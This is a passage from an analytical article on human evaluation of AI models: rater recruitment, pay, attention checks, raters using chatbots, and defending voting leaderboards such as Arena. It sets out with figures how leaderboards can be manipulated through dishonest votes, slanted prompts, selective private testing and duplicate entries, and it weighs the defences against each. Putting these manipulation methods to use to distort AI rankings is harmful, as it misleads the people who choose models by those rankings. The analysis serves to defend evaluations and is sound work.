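| **Patients: at least moderately complete** | 64.7% | 88.1% |
| **Patients: at least moderately trustworthy** | 50.7% | 93.3% |
| **Oncologists: great or excellent empathy** | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| **Patients: great or excellent empathy** | 16.9% | 70.3% |

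The two panels used different scales for completeness, so 97.6% and 64.7% aren't directly comparable. But the oncologists rated GPT-4's responses about as complete as the physicians', while the patients rated them much less complete. Both panels used the same five-point scale for empathy and reached opposite conclusions.

Bai and colleagues needed both oncologists and patients to evaluate GPT-4's answers. The oncologists judged GPT-4 nearly as accurate as physicians and kinder, but their ratings alone would not have shown that patients distrusted about half of its answers. The patients' distrust was a poor guide to accuracy, because the oncologists found medical errors in only 3.1% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 2.0% of the physicians'.

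Other lay people might not have agreed with these patients. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large sample of online participants found a chatbot's answers more empathic than those physicians had written on a public forum. This may be partly because the physicians were answering strangers, but people are also more easily pleased by a warm reply when the illness is someone else's. Even the 20 patients were judging answers to other people's questions. Ordinary crowd workers are a doubtful substitute for cancer patients when the question is how those patients will react to an answer.

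### Assigning the questions

Experts should judge questions of fact and safety, with references at hand and without knowing which model or person wrote the answer. A majority vote is a poor way to combine their verdicts on safety. If each of three experts independently has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous error, a majority will notice it only 65% of the time, but at least one will notice it 94% of the time. One expert's objection should therefore be enough to prompt a second look, even though this will produce some false alarms.

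The people who will use the answers should rate their clarity and usefulness. The firm's customers can say whether they understood an explanation of their bill, and an accountant's opinion of its style matters much less.

When a fluent error would do harm, the evaluator needs both experts and lay raters. If a customer reports a shock from an appliance, an electrician should check the advice, because customers may like an answer that would injure them. Customers should also read it and say what they would do next, because they may misread an answer that the electrician approves. The evaluator should keep the two results separate, since a high mark for warmth could hide a dangerous mistake in an average. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of studies, found that answers with higher empathy ratings sometimes had more potential for harm.

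## Paying, screening and checking recruited raters

An evaluator who recruits raters can decide who takes part, what they learn beforehand, how much they earn and whose judgements count. An open platform has little control over any of this. But most of these controls also make recruited raters less like ordinary users, who skim long answers and don't have to pass attention checks.

### Eligibility rules

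Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, asked whether people prefer a chatbot's usual text or a small interactive page built for their question. They recruited 428 raters on Prolific who had each completed more than 1,000 tasks and had over 90% of them approved by clients. All the raters were employed, had at least a bachelor's degree, spoke English as their first language, lived in the United States and used chatbots regularly. Three raters judged each pair of responses, and their agreement was a respectable 0.525 after correction for chance.

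Rules like these exclude people who would struggle with the task, but also many people an evaluator may want to hear from. Only 2.3% of the raters were 65 or older, no doubt partly because raters had to have jobs. A firm with mostly retired customers would learn little from this pool.

The approval requirement probably excluded hardly anyone. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined 712,930 Prolific submissions in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* and found that clients approved about 99.7% of those they ruled on. Even a stricter threshold guarantees little. Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, admitting only Americans with approval rates above 98%. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using AI to write answers, against 84% on Mechanical Turk. About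 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. The exact percentages are uncertain because each site had only about 50 participants, but the choice of marketplace clearly mattered more than the approval score.

### Instructions, training and pay

Instructions and training help correct raters' misunderstandings before they affect the results. Lin and colleagues, in their study of AI-generated videos, showed raters examples of different levels of physical realism and explained the five-point scale. Raters had to watch each video at least once before scoring it, and they didn't know which model had made it. But a trained rater may notice a misplaced shadow that most viewers would miss. That is useful for judging whether the shadow is correct, but not for finding out whether people enjoy the video.

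Training can also teach raters to repeat the evaluator's opinion. Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017) describes weekly quizzes that encouraged Google's contract raters to answer like their colleagues. Google also gave them hidden test tasks whose right answers it had already chosen. Raters who strayed too far from those answers could work only one hour a day until their scores improved, so they had good reason to guess what Google wanted rather than give their own opinion.

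Paying raters by the task rewards speed. HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour comes to £2.25 for the median 15-minute session. If that fee is fixed, someone who finishes in 10 minutes earns £13.50 an hour, while someone who takes 30 minutes to rate carefully earns £4.50 an hour. HUMAINE requires at least three turns, so raters can't skip the conversation, but they can still rush the ratings that follow.

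An hourly wage removes this incentive, but a tight deadline can still make raters rush. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's contractors sometimes had only three minutes to check an answer on subjects in which they had no particular expertise, such as medication doses and state laws.

Higher pay may attract people who wouldn't work for £9 an hour, but it doesn't ensure honest work. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use AI on better-paid submissions, perhaps because those tasks were harder.

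### Attention checks and repeated items

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *RoFT*, paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to read passages one sentence at a time and guess where a machine had taken over from a human writer. A tenth of the passages included an instruction to choose "human-written" at every step. About a quarter of the workers failed this check.

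After the researchers removed those workers, 1,848 of 3,244 judgements remained, but agreement barely changed. Two workers chose the same sentence 18.3% of the time before the removal and 18.6% afterwards. The check caught people who weren't reading, but those who passed still did poorly on a difficult task, finding the exact sentence only 15.8% of the time.

Catching inattentive raters can still be worthwhile. Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer Model A, but a quarter of all raters choose at random. A's share falls to 57.5%:

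$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 57.5\%$$

A's margin above 50% has shrunk by a quarter, so the evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many raters (1 / 0.75²) to detect it equally well. If a check removed only the raters who caused this, and all of them, the evaluator would need only about 1.3 times as many (1 / 0.75).

HUMAINE's live monitor removed fewer than 1.6% of participants, but its raters weren't necessarily 15 times as attentive as RoFT's, because Petrova and colleagues warned people first, while Dugan and colleagues discarded those who failed. The HUMAINE monitor also checked what people typed but not how they voted, so a participant could hold a sensible conversation and then click "A" in all five categories. By discouraging one-word messages, the monitor made the conversations less like ordinary ones, in which people often write very little.

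Evaluators test votes with repeated items, showing a rater the same two answers again later with their positions swapped. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will contradict themselves every time, and one who chooses at random will do so half the time.

Unfortunately, careful raters also change their minds. Suppose a careful rater gives the same verdict on 80% of repeated pairs:

| Rule for five repeated pairs | Random raters who pass | Careful raters who pass |
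|---|---|---|
| **All five verdicts must match** | 3% | 33% |
| **At least four must match** | 19% | 74% |

The strict rule excludes two-thirds of the careful raters, and those who remain tend to be people with firm preferences. The looser rule keeps most careful raters but lets through nearly a fifth of the random ones. Repeating pairs in which one answer is plainly worse works better, since careful raters seldom change their verdict on those.

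### Limits per person and removing raters

Limiting how many judgements each person makes reduces fatigue and stops a few people from dominating the result. Lin and colleagues' raters each scored about 13 videos, while raters for two earlier benchmarks averaged 512 and 1,700. When the researchers dropped a random 30% of their raters, the models' scores typically moved by 0.03 points on the five-point scale. With only 20 raters, the scores moved by 0.20, slightly more than the gap between the joint leaders and the third-placed model.

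Limiting how many items each person rates can make a pool more like ordinary users, because full-time raters have less influence. But people who rate only a few items may never settle on a standard, which took the English teachers 10 to 20 stories.

Evaluators also remove some raters after collecting their ratings. Lin and colleagues looked for people who gave every video much the same score, copied one score across different questions, disagreed with other raters or seemed disengaged. They kept 352 of 459 people, and the correlation of 0.93 between rankings from random halves of the raters is based on those 352. Some of that consistency may come from the selection, since disagreeing with other raters counted against people.

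Removing raters who disagree with the majority is risky because they may want something different from a model. Suppose 60 raters like short answers and always choose Model A, while 40 like detail and always choose Model B. If an evaluator removes the 40 for disagreeing, the remaining data will look excellent, with perfect agreement and a 100% win rate for A, even though 40% of the original raters preferred B.

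In *LC-Score*, Tardy, Roze and Poupet (2023) tested whether such removals help. They had 26 Mechanical Turk workers rank 48 French news articles by reading difficulty, three at a time. The researchers then split the judgements randomly in half and found an average correlation of 0.65 between the scores from each half. Removing the workers who agreed least with the others didn't raise the correlation at any cut-off tested.

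Tardy and colleagues argue that disagreement helps to produce accurate scores. If two articles are equally difficult, about half the workers should put each one first, and the even split shows that the articles are close in difficulty. Removing the workers on one side would make the articles seem to differ. Another explanation is that some of the removed workers were careless, but losing their judgements left too little data for reliability to improve. With only 26 workers, the study is too small to show which explanation is right, though it gives no reason to remove people for disagreeing.

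An evaluator should choose the grounds for removal before seeing the results, and base them on behaviour that has little to do with taste, such as voting faster than anyone could read both answers.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A paid rater can also hand the work to an AI model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when asked to summarise research abstracts. Chatbots are well suited to that task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people use them to choose between two answers.

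In seven survey studies, *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers after 2022 than before. The earlier answers are a useful baseline because they predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022.

Sehgal and colleagues have the best evidence on how often recruited workers use ChatGPT, because they didn't have to rely on detectors or confessions. They matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the same people's records on Prolific. About 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1% of submissions involved it, with no detectable increase over more than three years. The 5% of workers who used it on the most submissions accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, so raters could also use ChatGPT when voting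 on AI models.

The true figure could be higher than 1%. The researchers saw only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. People who rely heavily on AI for their work might also be reluctant to donate their histories. But the study left out people who seldom use ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too high. In a separate survey, *Hybrid Panels* (2026) found that 6% of Prolific participants admitted using AI to write responses or choose answers, while 73% reported no use at all. The 6% is a share of people rather than submissions, so it is consistent with Sehgal and colleagues' 1%.

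If 1% of votes were AI-assisted, they would rarely change a ranking. Even if all of them went to Model A in an otherwise even contest, A's share would rise only from 50% to 50.5%. If the share of AI-assisted votes were 84%, as Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, the evaluator would mostly be measuring a chatbot's preferences. AI judges tend to favour their own answers, so raters who all consult ChatGPT could push OpenAI's models up the ranking.

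Raters' use of AI is hard to detect in votes. Xu and Malkin looked mainly for people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, but a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better has nothing to paste into the survey. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. An evaluator could record whether raters copy the two answers, but raters could avoid detection by taking a screenshot instead.

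Other common checks did poorly in Xu and Malkin's study:

- **Speed.** Suspected AI users took longer than other people, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, though the difference could be chance.
- **Comprehension questions.** About 67% of suspected AI users answered one correctly, against 91% of the others. Removing everyone who failed would have caught 15 of the 46 suspects, along with 14 other people.
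- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and the researchers still suspected at least 27.5% of using AI.

Asking people not to use AI costs nothing. On Prolific, the number suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none with this request, though the drop could be due to chance.

Researchers often rely on speed anyway. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Thirteen of the 44 took no action against the workers.

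Workers therefore risk little by using AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, clients approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were for tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI. But refusing payment because of a detector of doubtful accuracy would punish honest people. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, regardless of any suspicions. An evaluator can do the same and exclude the suspicious judgements.

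### Failures at data-labelling companies

Hiring a company to manage the raters doesn't remove these problems. Scale AI was supposed to use specialists for "Bulba Experts", a programme that helped train Google's AI. According to documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and described by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and ChatGPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. In a statement quoted in *AI Management* (2025), Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Even if those safeguards worked, the company had evidently let in many people who weren't doing the job.

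Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors were also fired for using AI. Internal instructions tell reviewers not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and to look for an overall pattern instead. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, says it bans AI use and immediately removes anyone it catches. The interviews don't show how common the problem is.

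Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Repeated items would often expose the random choices but not the sabotage, because someone who always picks the worse answer is consistent. The evaluator would need to include some pairs with a known better answer to catch both.

These cases mainly concern training data, but companies use the same kind of workforce for evaluation. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google says its contract raters help it measure how well its systems work. A client should therefore ask for individual judgements, with times and anonymous rater IDs, and have someone it trusts recheck a random sample.

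Closer surveillance might catch more cheating, but it would also put some people off. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about identity checks and worker tracking on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. Scale AI rejects the complaints, and regulators haven't found any wrongdoing. A pool that requires screen monitoring excludes people who refuse it, and their views about AI may differ from those of people who accept it.

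### How many raters to hire

The number of raters per answer depends on how reliable one rater is. The formula used earlier for the law professors' grades is called the Spearman-Brown formula. Rearranged, it gives the number of raters *k* needed to reach a target reliability *R* when one rater's reliability is *r*:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

If *r* is 0.3, a reliability of 0.80 takes 9.3 raters, so the evaluator needs ten. The benefit of each extra rater shrinks quickly:

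| Raters per answer | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.30 |
| **3** | 0.56 |
| **5** | 0.68 |
| **10** | 0.81 |
| **25** | 0.91 |

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used 25 raters for each item and collected 31,250 judgements of answers to 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. With so many raters per item, they could see that people were often divided between two good answers. With only three raters, there would almost always have been a majority, which would have hidden that division.

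The formula assumes that raters make their errors independently. Twenty-five people who ask the same chatbot are worth little more than one.

An evaluator who only wants to rank models should spend the money on more prompts instead. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 comparisons of two models, each by a different person. If *r* is 0.3, differences between prompts account for 30% of the variation in verdicts and differences between raters for 70%. The variance of the average verdict is then proportional to:

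$$\frac{0.3}{\text{number of prompts}} + \frac{0.7}{\text{number of judgements}}$$

With 25 raters on each of 40 prompts, the variance of the estimate is 0.0082. With one rater on each of 1,000 prompts, it is 0.0010, so the margin of error is about a third as large. Several raters per answer are worth paying for when the verdict on each answer matters, as it does for safety.

### What the sessions cost

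A thousand sessions of HUMAINE's median length take 250 hours. The table shows what 250 hours would cost at four rates.

| Raters | Hourly rate | Cost of 250 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **HUMAINE's participants** | £9 in pay | £2,250 |
| **Chen and colleagues' experienced crowd workers** | $16 in pay | $4,000 |
| **Google's US raters at the contractor GlobalLogic** | $16 to $21 in pay | $4,000 to $5,250 |
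| **Doctors, lawyers and PhDs hired through Mercor** | $60 to $200 charged to the client | $15,000 to $50,000 |

The professionals cost 5 to 17 times as much as HUMAINE's participants, at $1.30 to the pound. The real gap is somewhat smaller because Mercor's price includes its own share, while the £2,250 figure excludes Prolific's fees.

Removing raters raises the total pay if the evaluator also pays the raters it removes. An evaluator would need to collect about 1,016 sessions to keep 1,000 at HUMAINE's removal rate, and about 1,304 at Lin and colleagues' rate. The higher rate would raise the pay from £2,250 to £2,934.

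Crowd workers can still be the cheaper way to get a steady average. If one crowd worker's reliability is 0.3, the average of four has a reliability of 0.63, slightly more than the 0.58 of a single law professor in the 1968 grading study. Paying four crowd workers for 15 minutes each costs £9, while 15 minutes from one of Mercor's professionals costs $15 to $50. These reliabilities come from different tasks, so the comparison is only rough, and a steady average can still be wrong.

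## Protecting an open vote from manipulation

An evaluator who recruits raters can reject some of them, but an open platform takes votes from strangers, including people who haven't read the answers and people who want a particular model to win. The companies that make the models also have a lot of money at stake in the ranking, and they choose which versions the public judges. Arena has defences against all of this, but most of them reduce the openness that makes its votes valuable.

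### Careless votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voters could distort the ranking. They took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some of them with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st.

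Those two models moved in opposite directions, which suggests that chance moved them. Random votes narrow the gaps between models, here by about a tenth, but mostly preserve their order. Chance could shift these models five places because their scores were close to those of other models and they had few votes. The three together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, or under 1,900 each on average. The result is a good reason to distrust exact ranks in the middle of the table, but a much weaker reason to distrust the rank of a model with 50,000 votes and a clear lead.

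Nobody knows what share of Arena's voters are careless. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for them by comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about whole models. But few of Arena's visitors cast enough votes for this. Asking voters to write a reason would probably discourage random clicking, but it would also discourage people who came for a free answer.

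Throwing out voters who disagree with the majority would be worse. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers from four pairs of models to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students judged five qualities, including reasoning and writing style, with clear guidelines, unlimited time and help from the researchers if they asked. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27. Four students are a small sample, but if people this careful agree so little, a platform can't identify careless voters by disagreement alone.

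### Dishonest votes

Dishonest votes do more damage than careless ones because they all push the ranking in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues reran their simulation with supporters of one model casting 10% of the votes. The three models rose from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th. (The paper reports the last move as nine places, but the ranks it gives are eleven apart.) With 1% dishonest votes, two of the models rose two or three places and the other fell two, so at that level chance mattered about as much as cheating.

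In October 2024 the researchers also had a program submit 100 votes to the live site. All were ties, to avoid favouring any model, and Arena's checks at the time didn't stop the votes.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used a record of 1.7 million Arena votes to calculate how many votes an attacker would need to move a favoured model on the leaderboard. They assumed the attacker could recognise that model 95% of the time.

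| Move in the simulated ranking | Dishonest votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Second to first** | 696 | 45,000 |
| **Fifth to first** | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| **129th to 125th** | 381 | 24,000 |

The site picks the models, and the attacker's favoured one seldom comes up, so the attacker needs far more conversations than votes. The extra traffic gives the site a chance to detect the attack.

The number of dishonest votes needed to raise a model's rating depends mainly on how many honest votes it already has. Suppose a model with 3,000 honest votes wins half its comparisons against equally good opponents. To raise its rating by 20 points, an attacker has to increase its win rate to 52.9%, which takes about 180 dishonest votes. If the model had 50,000 honest votes, the same increase would take about 3,050. Both figures are about 6% of the honest votes, so a newly listed model, which has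 few, is by far the easiest to manipulate.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and also found that the number of dishonest votes needed to move a model grew roughly in line with the size of the dataset. Moving a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the total. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of it would be 100,000. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the researchers' dataset, so they are correspondingly easier to distort.

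All of these results come from simulations. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published theirs in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. That is mildly reassuring, although Arena wouldn't know about a successful attempt.

### What the defences cost

Three of Arena's founders helped write the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. The researchers warned Arena in August 2024 and then worked with it on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a test for suspicious voters. It was adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA, which tries to tell people from bots. The researchers also discuss stricter measures.

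| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Login** | Each extra identity costs money | People may act differently, or stay away, once they aren't anonymous |
| **Limit per account** | Needs more accounts | Keen honest users run into the limit too |
| **Proof of being human for each vote** | Pays for every automated vote | Every voter is interrupted |
| **Ignoring repeated questions** | Pays about $2.20 to prepare each new one | Common questions stop counting |
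| **Removing unusual voters** | Gets caught if the cheating is crude | Honest people with unusual tastes disappear as well |
| **Publishing slightly wrong scores** | Is easier to catch even when careful | Every reader gets a less accurate ranking |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that attacking a vote with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. If the vote ignored repeated questions, moving a model from second to first would cost about $99,000, at $2.20 for each of 45,000 conversations. But ordinary people also ask the same questions as each other, so ignoring repeats would make the ranking less representative of real use.

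A limit per account is difficult to set. The researchers mention the median number of questions per user as one possible limit, which would restrict half of the honest users. A generous limit would restrict almost none of them but would give an attacker more votes per account.

The test for unusual voters compares each person's choices with those of past voters and flags anyone whose pattern would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Even if it works perfectly, it wrongly flags about 10,000 of every million honest voters. In practice, it would probably most often flag people whose preferences really do differ, such as speakers of a language that the popular models handle badly, even though an open platform is meant to include them.

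No defence stops someone willing to hire enough real people to vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept this and aim only to make cheating expensive, which seems the right goal. A developer that would pay $440 for first place may not pay $99,000, and a larger operation involves more people who might reveal it.

Fleisig and colleagues consider two other kinds of manipulation that a check on voters would miss. Someone can ask many questions that favor one model and then vote honestly, or enter extra models that lower its rivals' rankings. In simulations, each method raised some models by up to 15 places, and the two together raised one model by up to 45.

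The researchers suggest countering slanted questions by sorting prompts into groups and giving every group equal weight. This removes the incentive to flood one group, but the results no longer reflect the mix of questions people ask. If 65% of prompts are in English and 1% in Hungarian, equal weights make a vote on a Hungarian prompt count 65 times as much as a vote on an English one. An attacker could then concentrate on the small groups. Weighting each group by its share of ordinary use, which an evaluator might do anyway to match a target population, would avoid that problem.

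A proposed defense against extra models is to give more weight to wins by models near the top. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

To guard against dishonest votes, they also want platforms to stop people from looking at many comparisons without voting. Most conversations on Arena end without a vote, so a strict rule would affect most of its visitors. Some would leave, and others would vote carelessly to get to their next answer.

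### A first place that depended on two votes

A ranking can be fragile even if every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking exactly.

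| Comparisons | Judges | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot Arena** | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| **Vision Arena** | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| **Webdev Arena** | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| **Search Arena** | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| **MT-bench** | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
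| **MT-bench** | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

One version of GPT-4 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, just ahead of another. The second version had lost one comparison to the model ranked 43rd and one to the model ranked 45th. Removing those two comparisons moved it into first place.

Two votes can do this partly because unexpected results have the most influence in a Bradley-Terry model. Each vote pulls on an AI model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. A defeat pulls with a force of 0.5 in an even match, and 0.95 if the AI model had a 95% chance of winning. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

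Still, two votes could change the leader only because the top two were almost tied. Suppose A beats B in 5,010 of 10,000 direct comparisons. A leads by 0.2% of the votes, so removing 21 of A's wins, or 0.21% of the votes, puts B ahead. The test mostly measures how small the lead is. Removing votes at random would rarely have such a large effect, because most of the lost votes would cancel out. The researchers found similar fragility in professional basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, but this is not taken as evidence that the games were badly judged.

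The table only weakly supports crediting the experts for MT-bench's sturdier result, as Huang, Shen and colleagues partly do. The ranking based on an AI judge also held up much better on MT-bench than any ranking did on the open platforms. Both MT-bench rankings used 80 carefully designed questions and only six models, with a bigger gap at the top. To test whether experts make a ranking sturdier, experts and the public would have to judge the same answers from the same closely matched models.

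The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative questions and having mediators check the votes. Asking about confidence adds a little work for each voter, filtering removes some of what people really ask, and using mediators brings back recruited raters. A simpler remedy is to stop treating first place as meaningful when the lead is this small. Arena's rank spread helps readers do that, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In some of the datasets, confidence intervals put one model alone in first place, but it lost that position when a small share of the votes was removed.

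### Private tests by developers

Developers can improve their ranking without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons of 243 models and accused the platform of favouring a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes with those companies. Arena, which had its own reputation to protect, replied point by point.

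| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Private tests** | Meta tested 27 versions in a month, and academic labs tested none | Any developer may test many versions if there is capacity, and the policy has been public since March 2024 |
| **Gain from picking the best version** | About 100 points with 10 versions, in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero |
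| **The same model entered twice** | Scores of 1069 and 1052, with four models in between | The confidence intervals overlap |
| **Share of the data** | 61.4% went to proprietary models | Open models had 40.9% |
| **How often models appear** | Up to 34% of a day's comparisons for Google and OpenAI models, 3.3% for Reka's | The best models appear more often to improve the user experience |
| **Training on Arena's data** | Raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% | The test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge |

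The two sides barely disagree about open models' share of the data. If proprietary models had 61.4%, open ones had 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure of 40.9%. Arena was objecting to a figure of about 9% for fully open-source models only, which excluded models like Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

They also agree that Meta tested many versions, but disagree about whether other developers had the same chance. Arena says that every developer did, and that large labs test more because they make more models. It counts nine private tests for Cohere in early 2025, including vision models. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never run any before 2025, when the researchers submitted some as an experiment, and they suspect that only certain companies knew private testing was possible. Even if a public policy is formally fair, it will favour companies in regular contact with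 the platform if smaller developers don't know how to use it.

Access to data matters because developers can train on it. A company that runs its own model receives every question Arena's visitors send to the model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. As Arena correctly points out, the training experiment didn't measure the preferences of Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings usually match Arena's closely, but that match might not hold for a model trained on Arena's questions. The experiment therefore makes an advantage on Arena plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

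Scale AI says it gives outsiders none of the votes behind its Showdown ranking, and no similar data less than 60 days old. This makes it harder to train models for the ranking, but it also stops outsiders from recalculating the ranking or looking for suspicious votes. Arena, by contrast, publishes part of its data, which lets researchers criticise Arena in detail.

### The best of ten equal models

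The argument over private tests is partly about simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true one plus some luck, and the developer has picked the luckiest. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x* and φ(*x*) is its height there, the expected error of the best score, in standard errors, is:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

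If a model wins about half of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is 1.6 percentage points. Near an even split, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the standard error of its rating is about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, it falls to about 6.3 points.

| Equal versions tested | Error of the best, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
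|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| **10** | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| **27** | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| **50** | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests is close to the 14 in the table. The 100 points that Singh and colleagues report can't come from luck alone. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that 20 versions gain about 50 points. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, since more versions should gain more.

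Their simulation allowed the versions to differ in quality, which luck alone doesn't cover. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, *s* the standard error and *c* the number from the table's second column. The expected gain then has two parts:

$$\text{real gain} = \frac{c\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} \qquad \text{luck} = \frac{c\,s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

For 20 versions, *c* is 1.87. If the total gain is 50 points and each version has 1,000 votes, about 8 points are luck and 42 are real. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and it has in mind cases like this one, where most of the gain is real. But "real" means only that Arena's voters prefer the version, which could be because it is more accurate or because it is chattier.

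Arena could remove the part of the gain that comes from luck by discarding the votes from the private test and scoring the winner only on new ones. The winner's expected error would then be zero, because the new votes weren't used to choose it. If Arena combined 1,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, a third of the 17 points would remain. New votes from the same kind of voters wouldn't remove the other part of the gain, because a version chosen to please Arena's visitors would still please them.

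The experiment with identical models also fits the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues entered one of Cohere's models twice under different names and got scores 17 points apart. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the difference is unremarkable, as Arena says. But four other models ranked between the two copies, and a developer who could publish only the better score would have gained from the difference.

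A developer can also release near-identical models openly and let each collect its own votes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, using Arena's scores from January 2026. Adding one copy raised some models' best rank by seven places or more. The gains were largest in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as coding and expert prompts.

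Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance, and then never let a model score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1060 and the second 1085, both get 1060. If the scores are the other way round, the first keeps its 1085. On average the developer does no better than with a single entry, because it had to guess which copy would score higher before seeing the votes.

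Using a developer's ranking of its own models requires nothing from voters, so it is among the defences that restrict openness least. But a developer may misjudge its models and lower the position of a good one. Hays and colleagues therefore also propose a version that ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to separate the models clearly.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

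In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on Arena. Meta had earned that place with an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that people couldn't download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own policy.

The experimental version's high score was probably a fair measure of how much Arena's voters liked it. But a firm that chose Maverick because of its rank would have got a different model from the one they had voted on, and more votes would not have prevented that.

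Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and must release the model within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the result.

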